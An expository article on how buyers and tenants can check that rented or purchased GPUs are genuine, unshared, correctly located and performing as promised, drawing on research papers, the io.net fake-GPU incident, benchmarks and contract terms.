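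### Dependence on the manufacturer

Nvidia designs the GPU, burns a secret into it, certifies its key, signs its firmware, publishes the reference hashes, and runs the servers that list revoked certificates. Intel's service can confirm that a report matches Nvidia's records, but it cannot independently verify those records.

Relying on Nvidia's word is acceptable for most purchases. The buyer wants to know whether Nvidia made the chip, and Nvidia is best placed to know. It also has little reason to certify fakes, which would compete with its own products. A buyer who checks a serial number already relies on Nvidia's records in much the same way.

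The arrangement is riskier if Nvidia makes a serious mistake or has interests that conflict with the buyer's. Someone who stole one of its main signing keys could certify fakes, and verifiers would accept them until Nvidia revoked the key. Nvidia could also make a genuine, working GPU fail the check by revoking its certificate or by no longer answering requests from a particular country.

A valid signature on firmware shows that Nvidia approved it, but buyers can't easily find out what the firmware does because most of it is closed-source. Gu and colleagues tried to read every setting that the host can reach on an H100, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode on, 1,042 of those reads still returned data. There is no public explanation of what all of these settings do, and the researchers called on Nvidia to provide one. They also found that some control information travels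 between the CPU and GPU unencrypted. However, the weaknesses they reported concern data in transit and would not let a forger imitate a genuine chip.

Public records could make the manufacturer easier to check. Rezabek and colleagues suggest a public registry of virtual TPM keys, which would expose any key that two machines shared. A similar registry for GPUs could reveal whether Nvidia had certified the same identity twice. It would not expose a hidden function in the firmware, which may be the greater danger for buyers who distrust a foreign manufacturer. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* instead proposes identifying a GPU by small differences in its timing, which requires no key from Nvidia.

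## Testing rented GPUs without the manufacturer's keys

In April 2024 Ahmad Shadid, the chief executive of io.net, reported that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to join his network. io.net rents out GPUs that belong to other companies and private owners. The owners expected io.net to reward them with its own cryptocurrency, so they could profit if the network counted their machines, even if nobody rented them. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* quotes Shadid calling the effort to remove the fakes a "multi-day game of cat and mouse".

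Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that some people sold virtual GPUs, and others used leaked user IDs to make non-existent machines appear in io.net's public list. The list had recently shown more than half a million machines. io.net's own tests reduced the number to 120,000 "verified" ones, but cheats had beaten those tests too, and the company finally settled on about 12,000 real GPUs. Up to nine in ten of the "verified" machines may therefore have been fake, though the true share is probably lower because a security update also cut off honest owners. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024) reports that active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000, partly because some owners had not yet restarted and updated their software.

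All these figures come from io.net, which had an interest in being seen as the victim of an attack rather than as a company that had exaggerated its size. Critics had already questioned its numbers. An executive defended it publicly by saying that the network served "tens of thousands of compute hours per month". If he meant GPU-hours, a hundred GPUs running continuously could have supplied them. Hardly anyone was trying to rent the other machines, so few customers would have discovered that a GPU didn't exist.

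Networks can't rely on the model name, memory size or serial number that a device reports, because anyone who controls the machine can alter the software that reports them. An owner could write a program that makes a laptop report eight H100s. Recent data-centre GPUs can be checked with a manufacturer's key, but many GPUs on open networks are consumer cards, which don't support that check. A tester can instead demand work that is hard to do without the claimed hardware, such as a large amount of correct arithmetic in a short time.

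io.net now does this every hour, according to its guide for owners, *Proof of Work*. Each device has to find a number that, when hashed, gives a result with a certain number of zeros at the start. Nobody knows a better method than trying one number after another, so finding the answer takes a lot of computation, while checking it takes a single hash. The test also checks the device's memory size, because GPUs with different amounts of memory can hash at similar speeds. It takes up to 15 minutes of each hour.

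The time a GPU takes to solve such a puzzle depends heavily on luck, and *Proof of Work* acknowledges that a correctly configured device will occasionally run out of time. Suppose a network sets a time limit that an honest GPU misses on 5% of puzzles. A GPU half as fast would still meet that limit on about 78% of puzzles. If the network instead limits the total time for 20 puzzles, again so that an honest GPU fails 5% of the time, the slower GPU passes only about 7% of the time.

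Hash puzzles also test the wrong part of the chip. AI programs spend most of their time multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers) on special circuits that Nvidia calls tensor cores, and ordinary hashing doesn't use these. A tenant who wants to know whether a GPU is good at AI work should give it matrices to multiply.

### Timed challenges

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, because each of the n² numbers in the result requires n multiplications and about n additions. For n = 16,384, this is 8.8 trillion operations. Nvidia gives the SXM version of the H100 a peak rate of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the A100 a peak of 312 trillion. The multiplication therefore takes at least 8.9 milliseconds on an H100 and 28.2 on an A100. Nvidia also advertises twice that rate for the H100, but only for matrices with zeros in a particular pattern, which the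 tenant can avoid by using random numbers.

A tenant who suspects that a rented "H100" is really an A100 could test it as follows.

1. The tenant sends a fresh random number and starts a clock. The GPU uses the number as a seed to generate two matrices. Sending the matrices themselves would be slow, since each takes up 537 MB.
2. The GPU multiplies the matrices, hashes the product, and uses the hash as the seed for the next pair. It repeats this 1,000 times.
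3. The provider returns all 1,000 hashes, and the tenant stops the clock.
4. The tenant picks some of the steps at random, asks for the products from those steps, and checks them.

The fresh seed prevents the provider from preparing the answers in advance. Each pair of matrices depends on the previous product, so the provider can't run the 1,000 steps in parallel on different machines. The tenant should time the test with its own clock, because the provider's hypervisor controls the clock inside a virtual machine.

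At peak rates, the multiplications take 8.9 seconds on an H100 and 28.2 seconds on an A100. Real programs run below the peak. At 70% of its peak rate, an H100 needs 12.7 seconds, plus some time to generate and hash the matrices. A 20-second deadline would allow for this, and an A100 would miss it even at its peak rate. Ideally, the tenant would first time the same program on an H100 known to be real and set the deadline from the result.

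The tenant needs to run many multiplications because a single one takes only 19 ms longer on an A100 than on an H100, and the delay on a long internet connection can easily vary by that much. Over 1,000 multiplications, the gap grows to more than 15 seconds, even if the H100 runs at 70% of its peak and the A100 at 100%, so a few hundred milliseconds of network delay no longer matter.

Checking the products takes much less computation than computing them if the tenant uses a method that the mathematician Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. To check whether C is the product of A and B, the tenant picks a random list r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. For matrices of this size, the check takes about 5,500 times fewer operations than the full multiplication. A wrong product passes one round with a probability of at most one half,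 so 20 rounds reduce the risk to about one in a million. The tenant must choose r after receiving C, since a provider who knew r could design an error that the check would miss.

An A100 at its peak rate would have to skip at least 29% of the steps to finish within 20 seconds. If the tenant checks 20 random steps, the skipping will go undetected about once in 1,000 attempts.

Computers round the results of ordinary decimal arithmetic, so the two sides of the comparison may differ slightly even when the GPU has done the work correctly. The tenant has to allow a small difference or use whole numbers, which need no rounding. If the tenant allows too large a difference, the provider could use less precise arithmetic without being caught. An A100 can do 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit rate, which would reduce its time to about 14 seconds.

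A pass shows that some hardware computed at the required speed, but not that the tenant has rented an H100. Two A100s sharing each multiplication might also meet the deadline. An H200 would pass, and an H100 would pass as an H200, because the two have the same peak rate and differ mainly in their memory. The provider could also relay the challenge to a real H100 elsewhere, since a few milliseconds of extra delay wouldn't be noticeable in a 20-second test. A tenant with many GPUs can make relaying harder by challenging all of them at once, because one real H100 can't do the work of 100 in the same 20 seconds.

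A failed test shows that the tenant is getting less computing power than the contract promised, but it doesn't prove fraud, since a genuine GPU may be slow.

### Tests for shared GPUs

If a provider secretly gives a tenant only a fixed part of a GPU, the tenant can easily find out, because a seventh of an H100 will fail any test designed for a whole one. Sharing is harder to detect when tenants take turns on a whole GPU, because each tenant gets its full speed whenever the others are idle.

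Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, measured how much a second program slows down a test. They wanted to help outsiders find out whether a GPU's owner is secretly using it for something else, which is much the same problem. They designed four probes:

- a hash puzzle that also needs a lot of memory
- a long series of squarings, each of which needs the previous result, so that extra processors can't shorten the series
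- a puzzle made of matrix multiplications, which uses the tensor cores
- a test of whether data is still in the GPU's own memory

They ran the first two on a T4, an older and much weaker data-centre GPU, and the other two on an H100. In most of the trials, the GPU was running a language model at the same time. The table gives the average time for each of the first three probes.

| Probe | GPU | Alone | With a 2 GB model | With a 9 GB model | With a 48 GB model |
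|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | T4 | 19.0 s | 33.3 s | 51.6 s | Too large for the T4 |
| Repeated squaring | T4 | 5.1 s | 6.9 s | 9.3 s | Too large for the T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | H100 | 2.3 s | 3.0 s | 3.8 s | 4.7 s |

Even the smallest model slowed every probe by about a third or more, so a tenant could easily notice a neighbour this busy. Repeated squaring seems the most useful of the three probes for a quick check, because its time varied by only about 0.02 seconds between runs on an otherwise idle T4. The time to solve a hash puzzle depends on luck, so a tenant would have to average over many puzzles. But the delay is a poor guide to the size of the neighbour's model. A 12 GB model, not shown in the table, slowed the squaring probe less than the 2 GB model did, to 6.0 seconds, probably because the larger model relied on different circuits.

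The fourth probe tests memory. A provider could promise a tenant 80 GB of GPU memory, secretly let someone else use half of it, and keep any of the tenant's data that no longer fits in the server's ordinary memory. The tenant's programs would still run, but more slowly, because the connection between the GPU and the server is many times slower than the GPU's memory.

To detect this, the checker first fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data, which the provider can't compress. Monfared and colleagues used 60 GB. At an unpredictable moment the checker sends a nonce, and the GPU has to compute a hash by reading the data in an order that depends on the nonce. If the data has moved to the server's memory, the answer arrives late. In the trials it was more than 350 ms late, compared with a network delay of about 25 ms. The delay also appeared when a 48 GB model ran on the same 96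 GB GPU, because some of the 60 GB of random data no longer fitted.

The random timing matters because a provider that knew when the next test was due, as an owner on io.net roughly does, could move the data back just beforehand. Monfared and colleagues sent each challenge at a random moment within two minutes of the last one. The challenges used hardly any power and barely slowed the other programs on the GPU, while the other three probes noticeably slowed them. However, the test data has to stay in memory the whole time, and few tenants can spare 60 GB. The rest could instead run the test before they start work, or time a part of their own program that reads a lot of memory.

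Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as "heuristic indicators of usage" rather than proofs. They don't set thresholds or report how often the probes would miss a neighbour or raise a false alarm. The trials also don't include a provider who recognises the probe and pauses the neighbour's work until the probe finishes. Repeated tests at random times can help distinguish a neighbour from a power limit on the GPU, since a neighbour's work usually starts and stops, whereas a power limit stays in place.

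### Timing fingerprints

The tests so far measure how fast a GPU is. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, published in June 2026, Faruk and Taylan Alpay try to identify the GPU from tiny delays inside it.

A GPU contains many small processors, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). An H200 has 132 of them and a B200 has 148. They lie at different distances from each part of the memory, so some reads take slightly longer than others. The test program uses one SM at a time. It makes a series of reads in which each result gives the address of the next, so the GPU can't overlap them. It then records the average number of clock cycles per read. These averages form a latency map, a table with a row for each SM and a column for each region of memory. Any tenant who can run a program on the GPU can make this map.

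The Alpays rented five GPUs, one each of the V100, H200, B200, RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000. In the first three, they looked for groups of streaming multiprocessors (SMs) that are close to the same memory.

| GPU | SMs | Pattern in the map | Extra delay for reads from the far side |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 80 | No division | None |
| H200 | 132 | Two groups of 66 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 148 | Two groups of 74 | 30 cycles |

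These patterns fit the way Nvidia built the chips. The V100 has a single shared cache (a small, fast store between the SMs and the main memory), the H200's cache is split in two, and the B200 has two dies in one package. A provider would have trouble passing off a V100 as a B200 to a tenant who makes a map. But testing one GPU of each model doesn't show how much the pattern varies between units. The method may also fail to detect an H100 rented out as an H200, which is the hardest substitution to detect by speed, because the two have the same number of SMs and essentially the same die.

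Alpay and Alpay also claim that the map can identify an individual chip. Part of their evidence is good. A fingerprint has to be stable, and when they ran an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and made 358 maps, the typical reading varied by only 0.09 cycles.

It also has to differ between chips, and the evidence for that is weak. Alpay and Alpay compared the RTX 5090 with the RTX PRO 6000, and their program assigned every SM to the right GPU. But these are different products with 170 and 188 SMs, so a tenant could have distinguished them by counting. A tenant needs to know whether today's H100 is the same one as yesterday's, and the experiment doesn't test that. They acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for chips of the same model, but the two papers they cite are mainly about spying on other people's programs on a GPU. There is some reason to expect the method to work, because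 Nvidia turns off a few SMs on most large dies, often to avoid defects, and these needn't be the same ones on every chip. Someone would still have to test it on a few dozen GPUs of the same model.

Even a perfect fingerprint would show only that a machine hasn't changed since the tenant first measured it. If the provider supplied the wrong GPU from the start, later measurements would still match the first.

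The paper is also unclear about whom it protects against. It names the provider as the adversary, who may swap the GPU, misstate its location, or replay evidence from another machine, but its guarantee is for "cooperative hosts". The second description is more accurate, because a latency map is a table of numbers, and a provider who has recorded the map of a real B200 could return the same numbers with a little random variation. The certificate contains hashes of the program and its results, which would reveal whether someone altered them later but can't show that a GPU produced the results. Alpay and Alpay argue that a fingerprint would also expose a relay, because the other machine would have a different map, but the argument fails if that machine can send a copy of the right one.

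### Software attestation

The tenant would have more reason to trust such measurements if the GPU could prove it had run the test program unaltered. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger et al., 2022) tries to provide such proof for the A100, which lacks the attestation Nvidia introduced with the H100.

Ivanov and colleagues wrote a program that computes a checksum of its own code, starting from a random challenge. The checksum comes out wrong if someone has altered the code. An attacker could run an altered version while keeping a clean copy for the checksum to read, but this would require extra instructions, which take time. They therefore designed the program to run at 99% of the GPU's peak speed, so that an attacker could not hide the extra instructions in idle time. The program took 0.4941 seconds on average. They set the time limit at 0.4964 seconds, which a GPU running the unaltered code would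 exceed in about 0.5% of runs. When they added a single instruction that does nothing, the program took at least 0.4966 seconds.

The altered program thus missed the limit by only 0.2 ms, which is too little to measure reliably over the internet. SAGE therefore runs its checker on the same machine as the GPU, in a protected area of an Intel CPU. The tenant still has to trust a manufacturer's key, but it is Intel's instead of Nvidia's.

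SAGE also requires the checker to know the exact GPU model and clock speed in advance. Otherwise, a provider could run altered code on a faster GPU and still finish in time. A tenant therefore can't use SAGE to find out which GPU they have rented. An added protection, which makes the program rewrite parts of itself as it runs, reduced the speed to 75% of the peak, leaving more unused capacity for an attacker to exploit. SAGE was a reasonable idea for GPUs without their own keys, but a tenant with an H100 can now get similar assurance from Nvidia's check with far less effort.

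### Location from network delay

Tenants may also need to know where a machine is, for example because a law requires their data to stay in one country. Network delay can help because no signal travels faster than light.

Light travels at about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum (c) and at about two-thirds of that in glass fibre, or 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a computer at a known place sends a message and receives the reply after a time t. The signal has travelled there and back, so the one-way trip took at most half of t. The machine that replied can therefore be no further away than

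r = ½ × t × ⅔c

If the reply takes 0.79 ms, the one-way trip took at most 0.395 ms, and the machine is within about 79 km of the computer that sent the request. Repeating the test from computers in different places gives a circle around each one, and the machine must be where all the circles overlap.

Alpay and Alpay tested the method with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices whose owners register their positions. For the B200, 169 devices got a reply. The Alpays excluded one because its reply time was physically impossible for its registered position, which was probably wrong. The nearest of the other 168 received its reply in 0.79 ms. Together, their measurements put the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations that the Alpays tried. The V100 had fewer devices nearby. The closest gave a limit of 298 km, which may not be enough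 to establish which country the machine is in.

The results were much worse when a rented machine in Sofia itself sent the messages to computers at 30 known places. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the test couldn't rule out Reykjavik, about 3,700 km from Sofia. A tenant who cares about location should therefore use measuring devices near the claimed site.

A provider can delay a reply, but it can't make one arrive sooner than the distance allows. Extra delay enlarges the circles in which the machine could be, so a late reply proves very little. The machine may be far away, or it may be next door on a busy connection. An early reply is evidence that something is nearby. An honest provider can use this to prove that a machine is in Frankfurt, but nobody can use the method to rule Frankfurt out, because a machine there could answer late.

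The formula uses the speed of light in glass, ⅔c, but signals can travel faster. Radio signals in air and light in some newer hollow-core fibres travel at almost c, the full speed of light. A cautious tenant should therefore use c, which increases the limit from 79 km to 118 km.

A more serious problem is that the reply locates only the computer that sent it. In the B200 test, the devices contacted an open network port, and the GPU itself played no part in the reply. A dishonest provider could place a cheap computer in the right city to answer these messages and forward everything else to a GPU on another continent. To prevent this, the GPU would have to take part in the reply, but GPUs respond slowly and irregularly by the standards of this test. If a GPU's response time varies by just 1 ms, its location becomes uncertain by 100 km.

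### Repeating the work on a second machine

Some customers pay for results rather than time on a machine. They might send questions to a language model and receive answers without running their own programs. The provider can save money by using a smaller model or less precise arithmetic, or by inventing the answers. These customers can check the results by repeating some of the work on a second machine.

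A customer needn't repeat every job, because the arithmetic for sampling a shipment also applies to jobs. If a provider faked 10% of 10,000 jobs, a customer who repeated 100 chosen at random would have less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of missing the fraud, and the repeats would add only 1% to the cost. If the provider faked only 1% of the jobs, the same check would miss the fraud more than a third of the time.

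Comparing the results can be difficult because two GPUs that run the same job correctly often produce slightly different results, as Boniardi, Bishop and Haire (2025) explain in *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks*. The differences arise because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 twice gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds millions of numbers in parallel, and the order may depend on the GPU model, the software, and sometimes chance. In a language model, a tiny difference can change the next word, and then the rest of the answer may differ too.

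Boniardi and colleagues, who work for the rental network Lilypad, conclude that exact comparison can't work, even when both machines have the same hardware and software. That conclusion seems too strong. Programmers can often fix the order of the additions, though this makes the computation somewhat slower, and two GPUs of the same model should then produce identical results. But a network of strangers with many kinds of GPU can't easily arrange this, so Boniardi and colleagues propose three looser checks.

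- Train the model beforehand to give a particular answer to a secret question, and ask that question from time to time. This shows that the right model answered the secret question. A provider who discovers the question could keep the right model for it and use a cheaper one for everything else.
- Have a second machine answer the same question, and use another program to measure how similar the two answers are in meaning. A good but smaller model might pass, because its answers often mean the same thing.
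- Record how much memory and processing time the GPU uses during the job, and compare this with the usual pattern. The readings come from nvidia-smi on the provider's machine, so a provider who can fake a GPU's name can fake these too.

Monfared and colleagues cite research showing that GPUs of the same model make the same small rounding errors in a fixed calculation, while other models make different ones. A tenant renting an H100 could therefore run such a calculation and compare the errors with those of a real H100. A provider with a lesser GPU could imitate the H100's errors in software, but this would probably be slow, so the tenant should also set a deadline. The method can't distinguish one H100 from another.

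A single mismatch doesn't prove fraud. Rounding can cause one, and a genuine GPU occasionally makes an arithmetic error without reporting it. The customer should repeat the job on a third machine before accusing anyone, especially on a network where providers forfeit a deposit if they fail a check.

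## Measuring whether a chip or cluster delivers the promised performance

A genuine H100 may be slower than the H100 beside it, and a slow network or storage system may hold back a cluster of fast GPUs. Buyers therefore need to test performance even when they are sure the hardware is genuine, and to agree with the seller on the minimum acceptable performance.

### Why genuine GPUs differ

Some dies leak more current than others, so they use more power and get hotter at the same clock speed. A GPU constantly adjusts its clock to stay within its power and temperature limits. A leaky die reaches those limits sooner and slows down. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) measured such differences on five clusters, including one with 416 air-cooled V100s and one with 216 water-cooled V100s. According to *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), which summarises the results, performance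 varied by 8% on average and 22% at most, and the slowest outliers took about 1.5 times as long as the median GPU.

The differences between GPUs depend on the workload. *PAL* (2024) cites earlier measurements in which GPUs varied by 22% when they trained an image-recognition model, which needs a lot of arithmetic, but by only 1% on PageRank, which mostly reads memory. *GEM* (2026) found that the gap between the fastest and slowest GPUs in a single server grew as they handled more requests at once, because each came closer to its temperature limit.

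The server around a GPU can also slow it down. *GPUPHOT* (2026), a paper on software for astronomers, describes an H100 PCIe card that was limited to 220 W because its chassis couldn't sustain more. Nvidia designed the card for up to 350 W, so it would run heavy work more slowly than the same card in a better chassis. Uneven cooling has a similar effect, and *Lit Silicon* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) describes how it can affect several GPUs working together. Dust and dried-out thermal paste make an old GPU run hotter, so a worn GPU may lose speed long before it breaks. Midday heat changed the training speed of Meta's Llama 3 model by 1–2%, according to *Why identical GPU clusters diverge in production*, a blog post by the cloud provider CUDO Compute.

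In large jobs, the network may affect performance more than the GPUs do. *Unmasking Performance Variability in GPU Codes on Supercomputers* (2025) tracked the same programs over many runs on two American supercomputers, Perlmutter and Frontier, and found that network performance was the main reason running times differed. Running times varied by a factor of up to 1.4 for a small language model on Perlmutter and up to 3.2 for another AI program on Frontier.

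GPUs that share a training job usually have to wait for the slowest one at every step. Suppose seven GPUs in a server can each do 650 trillion operations a second and the eighth can do only 500 trillion. If they divide the work equally, the slow GPU reduces the job's speed by 23%. The average of the eight is only 3% below 650 trillion, so a contract that promises an average speed would give the tenant no remedy, and one that sets a minimum for each GPU is much safer.

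### The Silicon Data study

A study by the College of William & Mary, Jefferson Lab (a US government physics laboratory) and the company Silicon Data, described in IEEE Spectrum in April 2026, reported a spread of 34.5% in the computing performance of H100 PCIe cards and 38% in the memory bandwidth of H200 SXM modules. It attributed the differences to the chips themselves. One tenant could therefore get much less performance than another who pays the same price for the same chip model.

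Silicon Data has an interest in this result because it sells SiliconMark, the benchmark used in the study, which is worth more if customers believe that GPUs of the same model differ a lot. GamesBeat's *Silicon Data unveils SiliconMark benchmark tool for rented decentralized GPUs* compares the product to Carfax, which sells used-car histories. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, also runs Compute Exchange, which has opened a market in refurbished GPU servers, according to theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*. These interests don't make the measurements wrong, and two of the three partners don't sell benchmarks.

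SiliconANGLE's *Seeking the Holy Grail* (2026), an earlier reading of SiliconMark data, reached a different conclusion. It discusses more than a thousand benchmark runs and attributes the differences between identical accelerators to the systems around them, including their power, cooling and connections. Its weakness is that it praises one cloud provider, Lambda, at length and quotes two Lambda employees. It reports that Lambda's results varied more than those of some rivals and calls this variation "a feature, not a bug", although it may leave some customers with slower machines.

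Both explanations are probably partly right, but the 38% spread in memory bandwidth is hard to explain by manufacturing alone. A GPU's memory normally runs at a fixed clock speed, while the clock for its arithmetic varies with heat and power. The earlier measurements also showed very little variation in work that mostly reads memory. Differences in settings, or other programs running on the same GPU, seem at least as likely a cause. The spread between the best and worst units also tends to grow with the size of the sample, so a tenant can't use it to predict how a typical GPU will perform.

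A GPU may run slowly because the chip itself is slow or because its server cools it badly. An owner can find out which by moving the GPU to another server and seeing whether it stays slow. This test is worth doing because the two problems need different repairs. A cloud tenant can't move the GPU, but a well-written contract makes the provider responsible for its speed whatever the cause.

### An acceptance test for a cluster

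An acceptance test should start with simple checks of individual parts and finish with the whole cluster. If the buyer starts with a real training job and it runs slowly, almost anything could be at fault.

1. **Inventory.** A script records the model, serial number, memory size, firmware version and power limit of every GPU, as well as the network cards in each server. This catches missing units, mixed firmware and power limits that the seller didn't mention. Altered software can misreport all of these, so the later stages measure what the hardware does.
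2. **Memory and error counters.** The tester notes how many memory and connection errors each GPU has recorded, fills the memory with known patterns, reads them back, and checks the counters again. A rising count suggests failing memory or a bad connection, even if the GPU corrected every error. The tester should check the counters again after each later stage.
3. **Sustained load.** All the GPUs run at full power together for a day or more while the tester logs their temperatures and clock speeds. This catches cooling and power supplies that can cope with one busy server but not a full room. A light job could miss the problem. In the trials in *GPUPHOT*, the H100 drew at most 180 W while it processed an image, so its 220 W limit made no difference.
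4. **Single-GPU arithmetic and bandwidth.** Each GPU multiplies large matrices, copies data within its memory, and exchanges data with the server's main memory. The tester repeats each measurement and takes the median. This catches slow units and GPUs that the provider has secretly divided.
5. **Communication between GPUs.** The GPUs exchange data within each server, then between pairs of servers, and finally across the whole cluster. This catches bad cables, overloaded switches and wrong settings. Testing each server with two different partners helps to locate a fault, because a bad server will be slow with both.
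6. **Storage.** All the servers read training data and write large files at the same time. This catches storage that is fast for one server but too slow for many. The files have to be larger than the servers' memory, or the test may measure that instead.
7. **A real job.** The buyer trains or runs a model like the one it plans to use, and records the speed, the results and every interruption. This catches faults that appear only when the parts work together, such as incompatible software.

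One customer of Sycomp, a company that builds storage systems, required each server to read at least 24 GiB a second from storage throughout a standard test. If 64 servers need that speed at once, the storage has to deliver 1,536 GiB a second, and a test with one server shows very little about whether it can.

The real job needs to run long enough to include failures. *NVIDIA H100 GPU Benchmark Results*, published by the cloud provider CoreWeave, cites an average of about eight hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. At that rate, a two-hour test would have a 78% chance of finishing without a failure, and a 24-hour test only a 5% chance. A few interruptions in a day are therefore no reason to reject a cluster of that size. The buyer should pay more attention to how quickly the job restarts and whether the same server keeps failing.

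The job should also resemble the buyer's real work. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested GPUs that generated text for one user at a time. An H100 ran at a quarter to a third of the speed its memory suggested, probably because it often had to wait for instructions from the CPU. A buyer who tested this way might blame the GPU for a slow CPU. A buyer with thousands of users should test with many requests at once.

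### Setting a threshold

A tenant whose contract promises H100 SXM modules may worry about getting A100s instead. The H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and the A100 has a peak of 312 trillion. A threshold of 989 trillion would reject every genuine H100, because real programs don't reach the peak and can fall far short of it. *ShuntServe* (2026) measured about 55 trillion operations a second on an L4, a small data-centre GPU with an official peak of 121 trillion.

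The tenant and provider should therefore begin by running the agreed program on several H100s that both accept as genuine. Say the median result is 650 trillion. Next, they need an allowance for ordinary variation. *PRISM* (2025) reports variation of up to 14% between GPUs that do the same work and up to 6.5% between repeats of one calculation on the same GPU. With the worst of both, a slow but genuine H100 would reach

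650 × 0.86 × 0.935 ≈ 523 trillion operations a second.

An A100 can't exceed 312, so a threshold of 400 separates the two comfortably. That threshold would still work if genuine GPUs varied as much as the Silicon Data study suggests, since 34.5% below 650 is about 426.

But a GPU that reaches only 410 is 37% slower than the tenant expected, even if it is a real H100. The contract therefore needs a second threshold, perhaps 520. If a GPU scores below 400, the provider has to replace it and explain what it is. If it scores between 400 and 520, the tenant can accept it as genuine but ask for a repair, a replacement or a lower price.

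Other substitutions need a different test. The PCIe version of the H100 has a peak of 756 trillion operations a second. At the same fraction of its peak, it would reach about 497 trillion, which is too close to the 523 trillion of a slow SXM module to tell the two apart reliably. Memory bandwidth distinguishes them better, because Nvidia lists about 2,000 GB a second for the PCIe version and 3,350 for the SXM version.

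A test of arithmetic also can't distinguish an H100 from an H200, so the tenant has to test the memory. The H200 has a higher peak bandwidth, about 4,800 GB a second, but 38% below that is 2,976 GB a second, which a good H100 could beat. Memory size is a better test because it doesn't vary between genuine units of the same model. *GBEES-GPU* (2025) lists 141 GB for the H200 and 80 GB for the H100. Monfared and colleagues' memory probe would therefore expose an H100 if the tenant used 120 GB of random data, because a third of the data wouldn't fit.

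The best test therefore measures something that differs greatly between chip models but hardly at all between genuine units of the same model. *Same Function, Different CPU* (2026) gives an example from services that run small programs on whichever CPU is free. On Google's service, one type of CPU lacked special instructions for a common hash function and took 3.1 to 5.3 times as long as the others to compute it, a difference that a customer could hardly mistake for ordinary variation.

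Any threshold will reject a few genuine GPUs in a large order. If 0.5% of genuine H100s miss the threshold, about five in a cluster of 1,024 will fail, and the chance that all of them pass is less than 1%. The contract should therefore let the seller retest and replace individual GPUs before the buyer can reject the whole cluster.

### Ratings and public benchmarks

A small customer without the staff or time to test several providers can use SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX rating to help narrow the choice. For its second edition, Nanos and colleagues rated 84 of the 209 providers they track and surveyed more than 140 customers. The survey is valuable because customers see how a provider behaves in an ordinary month, which a rater with a trial account may not.

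SemiAnalysis also runs InferenceX, a public benchmark that measures how fast different accelerators generate text with popular language models. Buyers can use its results to choose an accelerator and judge whether a promised speed is realistic, but they can learn little from them about a particular provider's network, storage or repairs. Chip makers also have good reason to tune their software for the benchmark because so many buyers read it.

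A benchmark result is easier to compare if the tester records exactly what it ran. STAC, a firm known for audited benchmarks in the financial industry, tested a rented Lambda server with eight B200s and listed the versions of all the important software. A tenant with the same kind of server could install those versions and check whether the server matches the published speed.

Buyers should also ask who pays for a rating. SemiAnalysis publishes the full ClusterMAX report for paying subscribers and sells data and consulting, so some of the companies it rates may also be its customers. Silicon Data earns money from the benchmark itself. These payments don't prove bias, but a buyer can reasonably give more weight to a rater that publishes its method and names its customers.

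A provider may also perform better when it knows about a test. It can give the rater its newest servers, leave neighbouring machines idle, raise power limits, and have its best engineers answer every question. Some improvements last, such as the scheduling software that providers installed for the ClusterMAX raters and that later customers could use too. The rest may disappear when the raters leave. A rater can reduce this special treatment by opening an ordinary account under another name and testing at unannounced times. A customer can do much the same by renting a small part of the cluster for a few weeks before signing a long contract.

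Some middlemen inspect providers in person. SF Compute vets data centres and rents out their capacity. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that one promising new site in rural America turned out to be servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop.

### Service-level terms

An acceptance test measures a cluster's performance once, but a rental may last three years. A service-level agreement, the part of the contract that specifies the quality of the service, has to cover the rest of the rental.

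The contract should first define delivered capacity. The tenant should insist on counting only servers that pass the agreed health checks and can communicate with the rest of the cluster, because a provider may want to count every server that is switched on. The definition matters most for large jobs. If each of 128 servers works 99.9% of the time and their failures are independent, all 128 work at once only about 88% of the time. The provider could meet a 99.9% promise for every server, while a tenant whose job needs all of them couldn't run it for about 44 days a year. Spare servers solve most of this problem, so the contract should state how many there are and who pays for them.

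The way a provider charges also determines who pays for slow hardware. A slow GPU raises the bill for a tenant who pays by the hour, because the job takes longer, but not for a customer who pays for each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model produces. *Agora* (2025) surveyed ten cloud providers and found that several already charge separately for GPU, CPU and memory use by the second, mostly in flexible services that customers set up themselves. Billing by the second helps a tenant leave a bad machine quickly, but the tenant still pays the full rate while using a slow one.

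Repeat tests catch problems that develop later. *ClusterBench* (2026) describes a system that continuously runs benchmarks across a cluster and looks for results that have worsened. This works well for GPUs because a unit's speed relative to others stays fairly constant, so a sudden drop suggests a fault or a change of hardware. The tenant should use the same programs as in the acceptance test and note any software updates, which can also change speed. The contract should specify how often the tenant may test and whether the provider charges for the time.

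When a server fails, the provider should replace it within a fixed time, such as four hours, and move the tenant's work to a spare in the meantime. Restarting a faulty server often makes it look healthy for a while, so the contract should require the server to pass the memory, load and communication tests before it counts as delivered again. The contract could also require the provider to permanently replace a server that fails, for example, three times in a month.

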